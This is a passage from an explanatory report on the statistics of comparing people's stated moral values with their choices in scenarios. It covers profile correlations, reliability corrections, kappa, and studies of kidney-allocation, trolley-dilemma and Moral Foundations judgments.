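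| Fairness | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Loyalty | 4 | 3.5 | +0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
| Authority | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| Purity | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.16 | +0.04 |

The two columns of differences correlate at −0.04, so Ruth's original correlation of 0.5 came almost entirely from preferences she shares with everybody else. Where she differs from the average, her statements and choices are almost unrelated. For instance, she says she cares unusually little about purity but picks it unusually often.

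The correction makes a noticeable difference in real data. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* (Allik, Borkenau and colleagues, 2015) compared 4,115 people's ratings of themselves on 30 personality traits with ratings of them by a friend, relative or other acquaintance. The profile correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.57. Removing the average profiles and putting all the traits on a common scale lowered it to 0.41, although 15% to 22% of the pairs, depending on the country, agreed better after the correction.

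The raw and corrected correlations suit different purposes. The raw correlation is a fair measure of whether people choose consistently with their stated preferences. If Ruth says that care matters more to her than authority and chooses accordingly, she is consistent, even if her neighbours do the same. But if a system already has data on what most people prefer, asking Ruth is useful only if her answers help predict how she differs from them, and the corrected correlation is the relevant measure of that. However, differences from an average are usually small, so random errors in the answers make up a larger share of the corrected figures.

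Allik and colleagues also show that the mean profile correlation equals the mean between-person correlation once a researcher rescales both grids until every row and column has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each correlation is then the average product of the paired scores. Averaging these products along the rows gives the mean profile correlation, and averaging the same products down the columns gives the mean between-person correlation. So when a study finds high profile correlations and low between-person correlations on average, the gap comes from the average profile or from differences in level and spread. In the extreme case of A, B and C, subtracting the average profile leaves A with stated scores of (1, 1, 1) and scenario scores of (−1, −1, −1), which don't vary, so they can't be correlated.

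### How precise a profile correlation is

A profile correlation rests on as many points as there are values, which is seldom more than about a dozen. The standard way to find the margin of error is the method of the statistician Ronald Fisher. It starts by converting *r* to a quantity whose errors roughly follow a bell curve:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The standard error of *z* is 1/√(n − 3). For a correlation of 0.4 over ten values, *z* is 0.424 and its standard error is 1/√7, or 0.378. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from −0.317 to 1.164. Converting these limits back to correlations gives an interval from about −0.31 to 0.82.

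A person with a profile correlation of 0.4 could therefore have a great deal of real consistency between statements and choices, or none. For Ruth, with an *r* of 0.5 over five values, the interval runs from −0.68 to 0.96. With three values the method gives no interval, because *n* − 3 is zero. The interval for a correlation of 0.4 excludes zero only when there are at least 25 values. A between-person correlation of 0.4 among 200 people is much more precise, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.51.

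Fisher's method treats the values as independent draws from a large pool. Schwartz's ten values don't fit this assumption, because they are meant to be a nearly complete list and some of them, such as benevolence and universalism, are closely related. So the interval is only a rough guide to how much the result might have changed with a different but equally sensible set of values.

Averaging many people's profile correlations gives a more precise figure for the group. Allik and colleagues cite a calculation that 11 people with 30 traits each provide as much statistical power as 300 people with one trait. In Fisher's formula, each 30-trait profile contributes 30 − 3 = 27, so 11 profiles contribute 297, the same as 300 people with one trait (300 − 3). With ten values, each profile contributes 7, and a study would need 43 people to match that total. This assumes that the profiles are independent,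 which they are not if everyone shares much of the same profile.

Adding people makes each group average more accurate but does not add points to the correlation, which has ten whether the averages come from 47 people or 47,000.

### When shares add up to one

Ruth's five shares must add up to 1. This can greatly affect between-person correlations, but it hardly affects her profile correlation, because Pearson's formula subtracts her mean from each score anyway.

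Suppose Omar and Lena both rate care at 6, but Omar rates the other four values at 2 and Lena rates them at 5. In the scenarios, Omar picks care half the time and Lena picks it a quarter of the time, because her other values compete with it more strongly. Both chose as their ratings would suggest, but their shares of care choices differ despite their equal care ratings, which lowers the between-person correlation for care. This happens because the share depends on how strongly a person holds the other values, which the raw care rating doesn't reflect. Centring the ratings on each person's mean gives Omar +3.2 for care and Lena +0.8, which makes the comparison fairer.

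Psychologists call scores with a fixed total *ipsative*. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012) explain in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires* that if *k* such scores vary equally, their average correlation with each other has to be −1/(k − 1), whatever the people are like. This is −0.25 for five values and −0.11 for ten. The covariances between the scores and any outside measure must also add up to zero (a correlation is a covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1). If people who rate care highly pick care more often, they must pick something else, such as authority, less often, and a researcher could mistake this for evidence that they reject authority. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares cite an example in which a group of scientists gets a low average score for aesthetic interests only because their theoretical interests are so strong, though they may be no less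 interested in beauty than other people.

Greenacre (2021), writing about budgets, says that correlations between such shares make no sense. Adding an item to a budget reduces all the existing shares, by different proportions in different budgets, so the correlations between those shares change. Likewise, adding a sixth value to the scenarios could change the correlation between the shares for care and loyalty even if people felt the same about both.

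Cash and Oppenheimer, who had people divide 100% among the features of a house, reduce the problem by taking the logarithm of each share and subtracting the person's average logarithm. For Ruth, this changes *r* from 0.50 to 0.44, because logarithms stretch the differences between small shares. Zero has no logarithm, so they replace shares of zero with 1%. The new scores still measure only relative importance. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares prefer to keep the forced choices and change the scoring. They fit a model of how people compare options, similar to the Bradley-Terry model, and use it to estimate how strongly each person holds each value in absolute terms. This takes more work than counting choices but addresses the cause of the problem.

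### Hit rates and kappa

A researcher can also skip the correlation and count how often a person's stated ranking correctly predicts what they choose. Ruth ranks fairness above loyalty, so her ranking predicts that she will pick fairness whenever a scenario makes her choose between the two. The percentage of correct predictions is the *hit rate*.

If the ranking predicts 70 of 100 choices correctly, the 95% interval for the hit rate runs from about 61% to 79%. This is far narrower than the interval for Ruth's profile correlation because each data point is now a choice rather than a value, and there are many more choices. The hit rate is also more useful to a designer whose system will have to make similar choices for Ruth. However, it uses only the order of her ratings, so if she rates fairness at 5 and loyalty at 4.9, choosing loyalty over fairness counts as a full miss.

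A hit rate means little without the number of options. Guessing would get 50% right with two options and 25% with four. *Cohen's kappa*, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for prediction no better than chance. A hit rate of 70% gives a kappa of 0.40 with two equally likely options and 0.60 with four. In the first of Cash and Oppenheimer's studies, people's stated weights predicted about 82% of their choices among three imaginary homes, a kappa of 0.74.

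Chance agreement can be defined in more than one way. Dividing 1 by the number of options treats them all as equally likely. Cohen's original version of kappa instead uses how often the predictions and the person favour each option. Suppose every scenario sets honesty against kindness in different circumstances, and a researcher predicts Ruth's choices from what she has said about such circumstances. The researcher predicts honesty in 90 of 100 scenarios, and Ruth also picks honesty in 90, though not always the same ones. If 84 of the predictions are correct and the two options are treated as equally likely, kappa is (0.84 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.68. But two people who each said "honesty" 90% of the time at random would agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the scenarios, so Cohen's version is (0.84 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.11. It is much lower because Ruth's statements help the researcher predict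 that she usually picks honesty, but barely help predict when she will pick kindness.

Kappa does not correct for easy scenarios. If most of them are choices between Ruth's favourite value and her least favourite, the hit rate will be higher than if they are choices between values she ranks close together. Kappa also does not correct for a shared profile. If the average person's ranking predicts Ruth's choices as well as her own does, asking for her ranking has added nothing, even if kappa is high.

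### Checklist for a reported figure

1. Find out whether the points in the correlation are people, one person's values or group averages. If a paper doesn't say, the number of points often gives it away.
2. Count the points and look for an interval. For a profile or a set of averages over ten values, the difference between 0.3 and 0.5 may be noise.
3. Look for a comparison with the average profile or with other people's answers. Without one, a high profile correlation may reflect only what most people have in common.
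4. Check that both measures are relative or both absolute. Raw ratings and choice shares are a poor match when the comparison is between people.
5. See what happened to ties, flat ratings and answers such as "it depends", and how many people or questions the researchers dropped because of them.
6. For a hit rate, look up the number of options, the definition of chance and how often the scenarios set close rivals against each other.
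7. Look for the reliability of both measures, since unstable answers lower a correlation even when the underlying values match.

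## How unstable answers lower the correlation

People often answer the same moral question differently the second time. This adds random error to their scores, which lowers the scores' correlation with any other measure. A researcher who knows how reliable both measures are can estimate what the correlation would be without that error.

### Two kinds of reliability

*Internal consistency* is how closely the items of a measure correlate with each other. If a questionnaire has six items about care, people who score high on one should tend to score high on the other five. Researchers usually measure internal consistency with *Cronbach's alpha*, which rises with the number of items and their average correlation. Six items with an average correlation of 0.24 have an alpha of about 0.65.

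*Test-retest stability* is the correlation between people's scores on two occasions. People may remember their answers if the occasions are close together, which makes the measure look more reliable than it is. If the occasions are far apart, some people will have changed their minds, so the measure will look less reliable than it is.

A measure can have high internal consistency but low stability over time. *Temporal Stability of Implicit and Explicit Measures* (Gawronski, Morrison and colleagues, 2017) compared direct questions with implicit measures, which infer attitudes indirectly, for instance from reaction times. The two had similar internal consistency, but the average correlation over time was 0.75 for the direct questions and 0.54 for the implicit measures.

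Internal consistency can't be calculated for a single scenario, because there is no other item to compare it with. To measure its reliability, a researcher has to give it to the same people again, and most don't. In *To kill or not to kill*, Ni, Burns and colleagues (2023) reviewed 20 studies that developed or tested measures of life-and-death moral decisions. Seventeen of the studies used dilemmas. The reviewers judged only two measures to be sound, and one of them, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, uses general statements rather than scenarios.

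### Spearman's formula

The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out in 1904 how much unreliability lowers a correlation, an effect called *attenuation*. His starting point was that a score is the sum of a true score, which is the average a person would get over endless repetitions, and a random error. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in people's true scores. The formula is:

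observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose a scale of general principles has a reliability of 0.65 and a single scenario has a reliability of 0.70. If scores on each have a variance of 100, true differences between people account for 65 of that variance on the scale and 70 on the scenario. A correlation is a covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances. Random errors in the two measures are unrelated, so on average they don't change the covariance. But they raise the divisor from √(65 × 70), which is about 67, to √(100 × 100), which is 100. The correlation therefore falls to about 67% of its true value.

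With these reliabilities, the observed correlation would not be expected to exceed 0.67 even if people's principles matched their judgments perfectly. Dividing the observed correlation by 0.67 gives an estimate of the true one. An observed correlation of 0.22 gives an estimate of about 0.33, and the highest in Lombrozo's experiment, 0.36, gives about 0.53.

The reliability of 0.70 is an assumption, because people who judge a scenario only once give no evidence of how reliable their judgments are. If the reliability were 0.50, the correction would raise the correlation from 0.36 to 0.63. Either way, the correction turns a weak correlation into a moderate one, and a good deal of disagreement between principles and judgments remains.

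Reliabilities such as these describe how well a measure distinguishes between people, so they suit corrections to between-person correlations. Correcting a profile correlation requires knowing how well a person's profile of values matches their own profile on another day. Random error mostly cancels out in group averages, so unstable answers are unlikely to be the main reason Huang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.41 for people.

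### Who should get the kidney?

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested how often people change their answers to moral scenarios. They were concerned that developers train AI systems on such answers and usually ask each question only once. They showed people pairs of fictional patients who needed a kidney and asked which patient should get the only one available.

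They ran two studies. In the smaller one, the patients differed in how much longer they would live with the transplant, how many children depended on them, how much they used to drink and how many serious crimes they had committed. The larger study kept the gain in life expectancy but replaced the other features with elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, ability to work after the transplant and obesity.

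Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once in the smaller study and twice in the larger. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and sometimes swapped the patients' positions on the screen so that people wouldn't recognise the repeated pairs. They excluded any session in which a participant failed an attention check, such as one with a patient whose life the transplant would shorten. In the larger study, participants had to confirm every choice and changed it less than 2% of the time, so few of the inconsistencies can have been slips that they noticed. The analysis covers the people who answered at least half of the questions, 19 in the smaller study and 52 in the larger.

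Three of the repeated pairs in each study were meant to be easy, and more than 99% of the answers favoured the same patient. The others were meant to be controversial. In one of these, the second patient would gain 20 years of life, compared with 10 for the first, and could work longer hours afterwards. But the first had waited longer and had an elderly dependent. The first was underweight and the second obese. The first patient got 53% of the votes.

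The researchers defined a person's stability as how often they made their more common choice. Someone who chose the same patient eight times out of ten was 80% stable, and the minimum is 50%. Average stability was about 99% for the easy pairs. For the four pairs that clearly divided the participants, it was between 86% and 90%, so people departed from their usual choice 10% to 14% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%.) Two answers from the same person conflict more often than that. If someone picks one patient 86% of the time, two of their answers chosen at random will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

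Some people's answers were much more stable than others'. On the most divisive pair in the smaller study, 12 of the 19 participants never changed their answer, while four were only 60% to 70% stable. In the larger study, individual stability on the controversial pairs ranged from 50% to 100%, and only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer on any of the six repeated pairs.

Carelessness does not seem to explain the unstable answers. On the controversial pairs in the larger study, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. For the pair described above, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual ones. The number of features on which the patients differed did not explain much either, since one of the easy pairs differed on all five and people were still 99% consistent.

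Close calls were a better explanation for the unstable answers. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much weight each person gave each feature, then calculated how far apart those weights placed the two patients. For the controversial pairs in the larger study, this distance correlated at 0.43 with stability. People changed their answers most when their own weights gave the two patients nearly equal claims. The researchers say they have no causal evidence for this explanation.

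They also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of the pairs, and models of two different people on about 74%. A simulated participant who always followed one fixed rule would have reached about 88%, so more than half of the disagreement within a person could come from the model-fitting rather than from a change in the person. Even so, the difference between 80% and 74% is small, and a strong between-person correlation requires people to differ from each other much more than they differ from themselves between sessions.

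Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found similar results in a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*. The 404 people in the analysis judged pairs of kidney patients in three to five sessions and, on average, changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time. They changed their answers more often when the pairs required more trade-offs.

These results imply a trade-off in choosing scenarios. Easy scenarios get stable answers, but they reveal almost nothing about how people differ because nearly everybody gives the same answer. Controversial scenarios reveal more about those differences but get less stable answers. *The reliability paradox* describes a related problem with laboratory tasks, which can produce a robust effect yet measure differences between people poorly.

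### Retesting dilemmas and questionnaires

Answers to trolley cases and other *sacrificial dilemmas*, in which saving several people means killing one, might be especially unstable because these dilemmas are designed to make people waver. Rehren (2020) tested this in a master's thesis, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*. 241 people in Britain and the United States judged the same six dilemmas three times, about a week apart, on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". Rehren changed the characters' names each time to make the stories harder to recognise.

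Between the first two rounds, 48% of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint of the scale, meaning that the person switched from favouring the act to opposing it or the reverse. The reversal rate was 6% for the scenario in which a surgeon could kill a patient to give the organs to five others, and 20% for the one in which a visitor to a chemical plant could divert poison gas from five workers to one.

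Rehren compared the dilemmas with only the general moral statements from two questionnaires, the MFQ and the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire, which covers seven areas of morality such as family, property and fairness.

| Measure | Time between rounds | Retest correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrificial dilemmas, rounds 1 and 2 | 6–8 days | 0.58 to 0.74 |
| Sacrificial dilemmas, rounds 2 and 3 | 6–8 days | 0.65 to 0.85 |
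| MFQ, 123 students | 37 days | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| MFQ, 137 adults | 30 days | 0.46 to 0.75 |
| MFQ, 127 people | about 2.5 years | 0.68 to 0.73 |
| Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire, 137 adults | 30 days | 0.66 to 0.87 |

Rehren concluded that judgments of sacrificial dilemmas are about as stable as agreement with general moral statements. The comparison is rough because some of the questionnaire figures appear to be for people's average answers over several items, which should be more stable than their answers to a single dilemma. The MFQ figures for 2.5 years are the most comparable, since Rehren calculated them item by item, as he did for the dilemmas. They are about the same as the dilemmas' figures for one week. Since the dilemmas averaged 0.67 at first and 0.74 later, 0.70 seems a realistic guess for how well people's ratings of a single scenario agree with their own ratings a week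 later.

If people changed their answers because they had thought of a good reason, the changes should last, but mostly they did not. If each person had a fixed opinion and the ratings varied randomly around it, a rating that rose by one point between the first two rounds would on average fall back by about half a point by the third. The coefficient linking the two changes would be about −0.5, whereas it would be about 0 if changes lasted. For the dilemmas it was −0.39, which is closer to the value expected from random variation. People who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely than others to change their ratings. Only 16% of the participants said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about or discussing it. As Rehren acknowledges, these results do not rule out reasoned changes, because people can also reason their way back to their first opinion.

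However, Luttrell and Togans (2021) followed people's attitudes on 19 topics in five studies and found that attitudes were more stable when people saw them as based on morality. This was true even after accounting for how certain people were and how important they considered the topic.

### Using more scenarios

One way to reduce random error is to use more scenarios for each value, because errors that raise one answer tend to offset errors that lower another. The *Spearman-Brown formula* predicts the effect on reliability:

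reliability of *k* scenarios = *k* × *R* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *R*]

Here *R* is the reliability of one scenario as a measure of the value, which can be much lower than the scenario's retest correlation. A person may give the same answer about the poison gas every week because of a detail peculiar to that story, such as a chemical plant they distrust. The answer is stable but is weak evidence of how much the person cares about saving lives. If scenarios about the same value correlate with each other at 0.25 on average, *R* is 0.25, and four of them together have a reliability of (4 × 0.25) / (1 + 3 × 0.25), or 0.57.

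The table also shows the correlation a researcher should expect to observe if the scale of stated moral preferences has a reliability of 0.65 and the true correlation is 0.50.

| Scenarios per value | Reliability | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| 16 | 0.84 | 0.37 |

Two studies of the same people could therefore report correlations of 0.20 and 0.37 simply because one used a single scenario and the other used sixteen. The first few added scenarios raise the correlation the most. Even an unlimited number would raise it only to 0.40, because the scale of general principles would still be unreliable.

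The formula works only if the added scenarios are as good as the existing ones and measure the same value, so in practice averaging may help less than the formula predicts. *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017) tested 122 adults twice on five dilemmas with yes-or-no answers. Their average answers from the two tests correlated at 0.66, no higher than the typical single dilemma in Rehren's study, perhaps because a yes or no conveys less information than a seven-point rating.

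### When the correction misleads

Spearman's correction is valid only when the errors in the two measures are random and unrelated to each other. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* explains that other kinds of error can raise a correlation as well as lower it. For example, a tendency to choose high numbers on both measures makes the observed correlation too high, and dividing it by 0.67 raises it further.

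The correction also can't remove a bias that is the same every time. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a model of dilemma responses that separates sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and a general preference for doing nothing. Someone with a strong preference for doing nothing will refuse to push the man off the footbridge every time they are asked. If a researcher counts those refusals as respect for the rule against killing, the score will be reliable but will measure the preference for doing nothing instead.

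If a researcher underestimates the reliabilities, the corrected correlation will be too high. It also depends heavily on which of the two kinds of reliability the researcher uses for the scenario. With an observed correlation of 0.36 and a scale reliability of 0.65, a retest correlation of 0.70 for the scenario gives a corrected correlation of 0.53, while the 0.25 from the example above gives 0.89. The 0.53 estimates how well the general principle predicts answers to that particular scenario once random variation is removed. The 0.89 estimates how well it predicts a person's average over all scenarios of that kind, provided that this scenario is typical of them. If researchers report only "the corrected correlation", readers can't tell which of the two they estimated.

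Even with the right kind of reliability, corrected correlations can be very imprecise. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* reports a simulation, based on realistic values for laboratory tasks, in which the true correlation was 0.80. The corrected correlations ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no real correlation can exceed 1.

Finally, every change counts as error in a retest correlation, including a real change of mind. If people fill in the questionnaire and judge the scenarios on the same afternoon, and some of them change their views a month later, those changes lower the retest correlation but can't have weakened the correlation measured that afternoon. The correction will then be too large. Forced choices create another ambiguity, which Boerstler and colleagues discuss, because a person who thinks two patients have equal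 claims may pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without any change in their values.

Keswani and colleagues tried to separate noise from real change by estimating how much each feature of the patients mattered to each participant in each session. About half of the participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, which would make their early answers the better guide to their values, or working out what mattered to them, which would favor their later answers. The choices fit both explanations, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

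## Whether stated principles match judgments of scenarios

People who endorse a general moral principle more strongly tend to judge described cases by it more, but the tendency is often weak. Correlations between the same people's stated principles and their judgments of cases are usually between 0.2 and 0.6. The correlation depends on how closely the principles resemble the cases, how many cases people judge, and whether both measures use the same kind of answer.

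### Six principles and two trolley cases

In the most direct test, Lombrozo asked 336 people, most of them Berkeley undergraduates, about lying, assassination, torture, murder, stealing and forced sterilization. For each act, they could answer that it is never permissible (scored 0), permissible if it does more good than bad (1), or obligatory in that case (2). Each person's consequentialism score was their average over the six questions. The scale had an alpha of 0.65, and the mean score was 0.52. Most people gave a mixture of answers, ruling out some acts absolutely and judging others by their results.

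The same people rated how permissible it was to act in the trolley cases, from 1 ("definitely not") to 6 ("definitely"). A third read only the switch case, a third read only the footbridge case, and a third read both before judging either. Some answered the questions about principles first and others answered the trolley questions first, with an unrelated task in between. The order made no difference, so people were probably not adjusting their later answers to fit their earlier ones.

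The consequentialism score had these correlations with the trolley ratings:

| | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| People who read one case | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| People who read both cases | 0.36 | 0.25 |

With correlations of this size, the person in a pair who has more consequentialist principles is also more permissive about the trolley case roughly 55 to 62% of the time. Each correlation comes from 112 people, so the estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals from −0.02 to 0.34 for the lowest and from 0.19 to 0.51 for the highest. The correlations look stronger among people who read both cases, but a gap as large as that between 0.22 and 0.36 would appear by chance about one time in four.

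Lombrozo found better evidence that principles influence judgments by comparing ratings of cases read alone with ratings of cases read together. She divided the participants into two halves at a point near the middle of the consequentialism scale. The less consequentialist half rated switching as fairly permissible and pushing as fairly impermissible, whether they read one case or both. The more consequentialist half did the same when they read one case, but rated the two more similarly when they read both. If reading both cases simply made everyone more reflective, the less consequentialist half's ratings should have changed too. Lombrozo concludes that people's principles partly shape their judgments, perhaps by correcting a first reaction when a comparison makes an inconsistency obvious.

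The effect was small, however. A strict consequentialist would give the switch and footbridge cases the same rating, but even among people who read both, only 38% of the more consequentialist half did so, compared with 26% of the rest. That difference could be due to chance. The order of the stories also mattered. People rated switching at 4.59 on average when they read the switch case first and at 3.80 when they read it after the footbridge case. Lombrozo assigned the order herself, so differences in principle cannot explain the 0.79-point gap.

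Principles might also affect judgments more slowly, by changing people's gut reactions over several years. Lombrozo cites research on people who became vegetarians for moral reasons and gradually came to find meat disgusting. Principles could have this effect even if people never used them to reason about a particular case. Stated principles would then correlate positively but imperfectly with judgments, because gut reactions would only partly follow the principles.

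The question about murder seems the most relevant to killing one person to save five, yet in every condition it predicted the trolley ratings less well than the six-question score did. A single question with three answers is a crude measure, and this one barely distinguished between people. The average answer was about 0.34, so at least about two-thirds must have chosen "never". The wording probably contributed too, because each reader has to decide which acts a general principle covers. "Murder" usually means a wrongful killing, so a person can reject murder absolutely and see no conflict in turning a trolley, which they would not call murder.

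### Statements that resemble the case

Writing principles that describe the choice in the scenarios more exactly can reduce this ambiguity. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale does this for sacrificial dilemmas. *Utilitarianism* is the best-known form of consequentialism and holds that the right act is the one that does the most good for the most people. *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* describes two ways it departs from common-sense morality. Utilitarianism can require harming somebody for a greater good, and it allows no special concern for one's own family or neighbours.

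Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, argue that research based on trolley cases has studied willingness to cause harm for a greater good and ignored impartial concern for others. They designed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure the two separately. Four of its nine statements concern *instrumental harm*. One of these, in *OUS English Original*, is that innocent people sometimes have to die as collateral damage if more people are saved overall. The other five concern *impartial beneficence*, for example that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't really need if one could donate it to a cause that helps people effectively. Respondents rate their agreement from 1 to 7.

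*Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* reports how both parts of the scale correlated with people's willingness to sacrifice one person in two versions of a trolley dilemma, an impersonal one like the switch case and a personal one like the footbridge case.

| Part of the scale | Impersonal version | Personal version |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental harm | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Impartial beneficence | 0.11 | 0.10 |

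The correlation of 0.39 is well above Lombrozo's 0.17 for the footbridge case, perhaps because the statements are much closer to the dilemma. But 0.39 is still modest for statements this close, because anyone who agrees that innocent people must sometimes die to save a greater number has already accepted most of the argument for pushing the man.

The low correlations for impartial beneficence are easier to explain. Nobody on the trolley tracks is a relative or friend of the person deciding, so there is no opportunity to favor someone close to them. Someone who believes in giving most of their money to distant strangers can consistently refuse to push a man off a bridge. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes the association between impartial beneficence and dilemma judgments as unreliable, which is expected for a correlation of about 0.1 in samples of ordinary size.

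Combining different principles in one score can therefore make people look less consistent than they are. The two parts of the scale correlate with each other at only 0.13. A single utilitarianism score that weighted them equally would correlate with the personal dilemma at about 0.33, down from 0.39. In Lombrozo's study, views on stealing and forced sterilization may have diluted the score in the same way, although averaging six answers also made it more reliable.

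### Foundations and violations

The trolley studies use one or two extreme cases. The psychologists who built the Moral Foundations Vignettes (MFV) compared people's stated principles with their judgments of a much wider range of acts. They had 416 Americans aged 18 to 40 complete the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) and rate how wrong the acts in the vignettes were. They scored care separately for emotional harm, such as insults, and physical harm, mostly to animals, because people who judged one more harshly did not always judge the other more harshly.

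The between-person correlations for matching foundations averaged 0.51, far higher than the trolley correlations. They were 0.50 for care and emotional harm, 0.51 for care and physical harm, 0.40 for fairness, 0.56 for loyalty, 0.51 for authority and 0.58 for purity. Part of the reason for the difference is surely that most of the scores are based on a dozen or more vignettes instead of one trolley story. The acts, such as cheating at cards, are also closer to daily life, so people may have had more chances to form settled views about them than about runaway trolleys.

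Some of the agreement could still come from the shared rating format. The correlations between foundations that don't match suggest how much. For instance, people's stated concern for loyalty should have little to do with how harshly they judge an insult. Across all mismatched pairs, excluding the vignettes about liberty, the average correlation was 0.33. Some of that may be genuine, because people who care about loyalty often care about authority too. But a large part of the 0.51 seems to reflect general strictness or a style of answering rather than concern for any particular value.

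For two foundations, fairness and authority, stated scores correlated about as strongly with judgments of another foundation's scenarios as with judgments of scenarios about the same foundation. Stated fairness had a correlation of 0.40 with the fairness vignettes and 0.45 with the vignettes about emotional harm. The fairness result is not very surprising, because the two measures cover different kinds of fairness. The authority result is harder to explain. Stated authority had a correlation of 0.51 with judgments of disrespect towards parents, teachers and bosses, and 0.50 with judgments of degrading or disgusting acts. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, a measure should agree with other measures of the same trait and differ from measures of other traits. The authority scores barely meet the second requirement.

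When the researchers used all five stated scores together to predict each set of vignette ratings, the score for the matching foundation was always the strongest predictor. Yet the five scores explained only 17% of the variation in fairness ratings and 38% in purity ratings.

The same respondents also completed the Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale, which asks how willing they would be to violate a foundation for money, for example by kicking a dog in the head or renouncing their citizenship. This comes closer to asking people what they would do themselves. The matching MFQ scores correlated less strongly with these answers (from 0.14 for fairness to 0.33 for care) than with ratings of strangers' behavior in the vignettes. The vignette ratings were only slightly better predictors of the answers, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.36. People's answers may depend on how badly they need the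 money as well as on their values.

### Ratings and forced trade-offs

Ratings don't show which value a person would put first, so a study that compares ratings with forced choices between values could find low agreement just because the formats differ.

*Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* (Ahluwalia‐McMeddes, Moore and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to check. Participants completed the MFQ and made 160 quick choices between short phrases standing for different foundations. For example, they might decide whether it is worse to cheat to get ahead or to do something disgusting. The phrases are about as abstract as the MFQ's items, so the task differs from the MFQ mainly in its forced choices and time pressure. The table compares the results from the study's largest sample with those for the vignettes.

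| Foundation | MFQ and vignette ratings (416 Americans) | MFQ and quick choices (700 Britons) |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Fairness | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Loyalty | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Authority | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Purity | 0.58 | 0.38 |

For four of the five foundations, replacing ratings with forced choices lowered agreement more than replacing general items with concrete cases did. This comparison is rough because the samples and tasks differ. Some of the drop with forced choices also comes from correlating raw ratings with shares of choices. Still, a low correlation between ratings of principles and forced choices in scenarios may be only partly due to the scenarios.

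Ahluwalia‐McMeddes and colleagues also compared each person's stated order of the five foundations with the order implied by that person's choices. They used *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The average among the 700 people was 0.47. Five foundations make ten pairs, so, ignoring ties, a typical person had seven or eight pairs in the same order on both measures. Individual values ranged from −1, where choices completely reversed the stated order, to 1, where they matched it exactly.

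The group averages look much more consistent across the two measures. The foundations rank in the same order on both, except that loyalty and authority swap places (tau = 0.8).

The match between statements and quick choices does not seem to depend on careful thought. In a smaller study, participants who had to count musical tones while they chose made choices that matched their own MFQ answers as well as undistracted participants' choices did. The same was true in another study of participants who had drunk enough alcohol to impair their judgment slightly. If people had been consciously matching their choices to their stated principles, distraction or alcohol should have weakened the match. But many participants counted the tones badly and may have ignored them, and the researchers did not measure blood alcohol levels.

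The wording of a trade-off can also matter. Lombrozo describes research on people who consider a value such as biodiversity sacred. They tend to object when asked whether to sacrifice one species to save five, but pay more attention to the numbers when asked which trade to make. A researcher could therefore classify the same person as a deontologist or a consequentialist depending on the question.

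### Everyday problems

Huang and colleagues used forced choices in situations much less extreme than the trolley cases. They recruited 55 people born and living in the United States and kept the 47 who passed at least three of five attention checks. In a session expected to take two hours, participants completed the PVQ-40, then answered at least 107 of the four-option questions based on Reddit posts.

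Huang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.41 between stated values and choices, which was almost certainly calculated from group averages. They introduce that part of their analysis as a comparison of mean results. The same set of correlations includes one of 0.79 between their participants' PVQ-40 scores and published scores from other people, and two different samples can't be matched person by person. The 0.41 is also very imprecise because it rests on only ten values.

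The figure doesn't show how consistent a typical participant was. The raw results are public, so a researcher could calculate a profile correlation for each participant. The mean of those correlations might be well above or below 0.41.

Individual profiles would contain a lot of random error. When five situations were repeated in the same session with the options in a different order, people chose the same action 69.4% of the time (a kappa of about 0.59). Each person could choose a given value in only about 43 questions, so an estimate of how often they favour it would have a margin of error of at least 13 to 15 percentage points.

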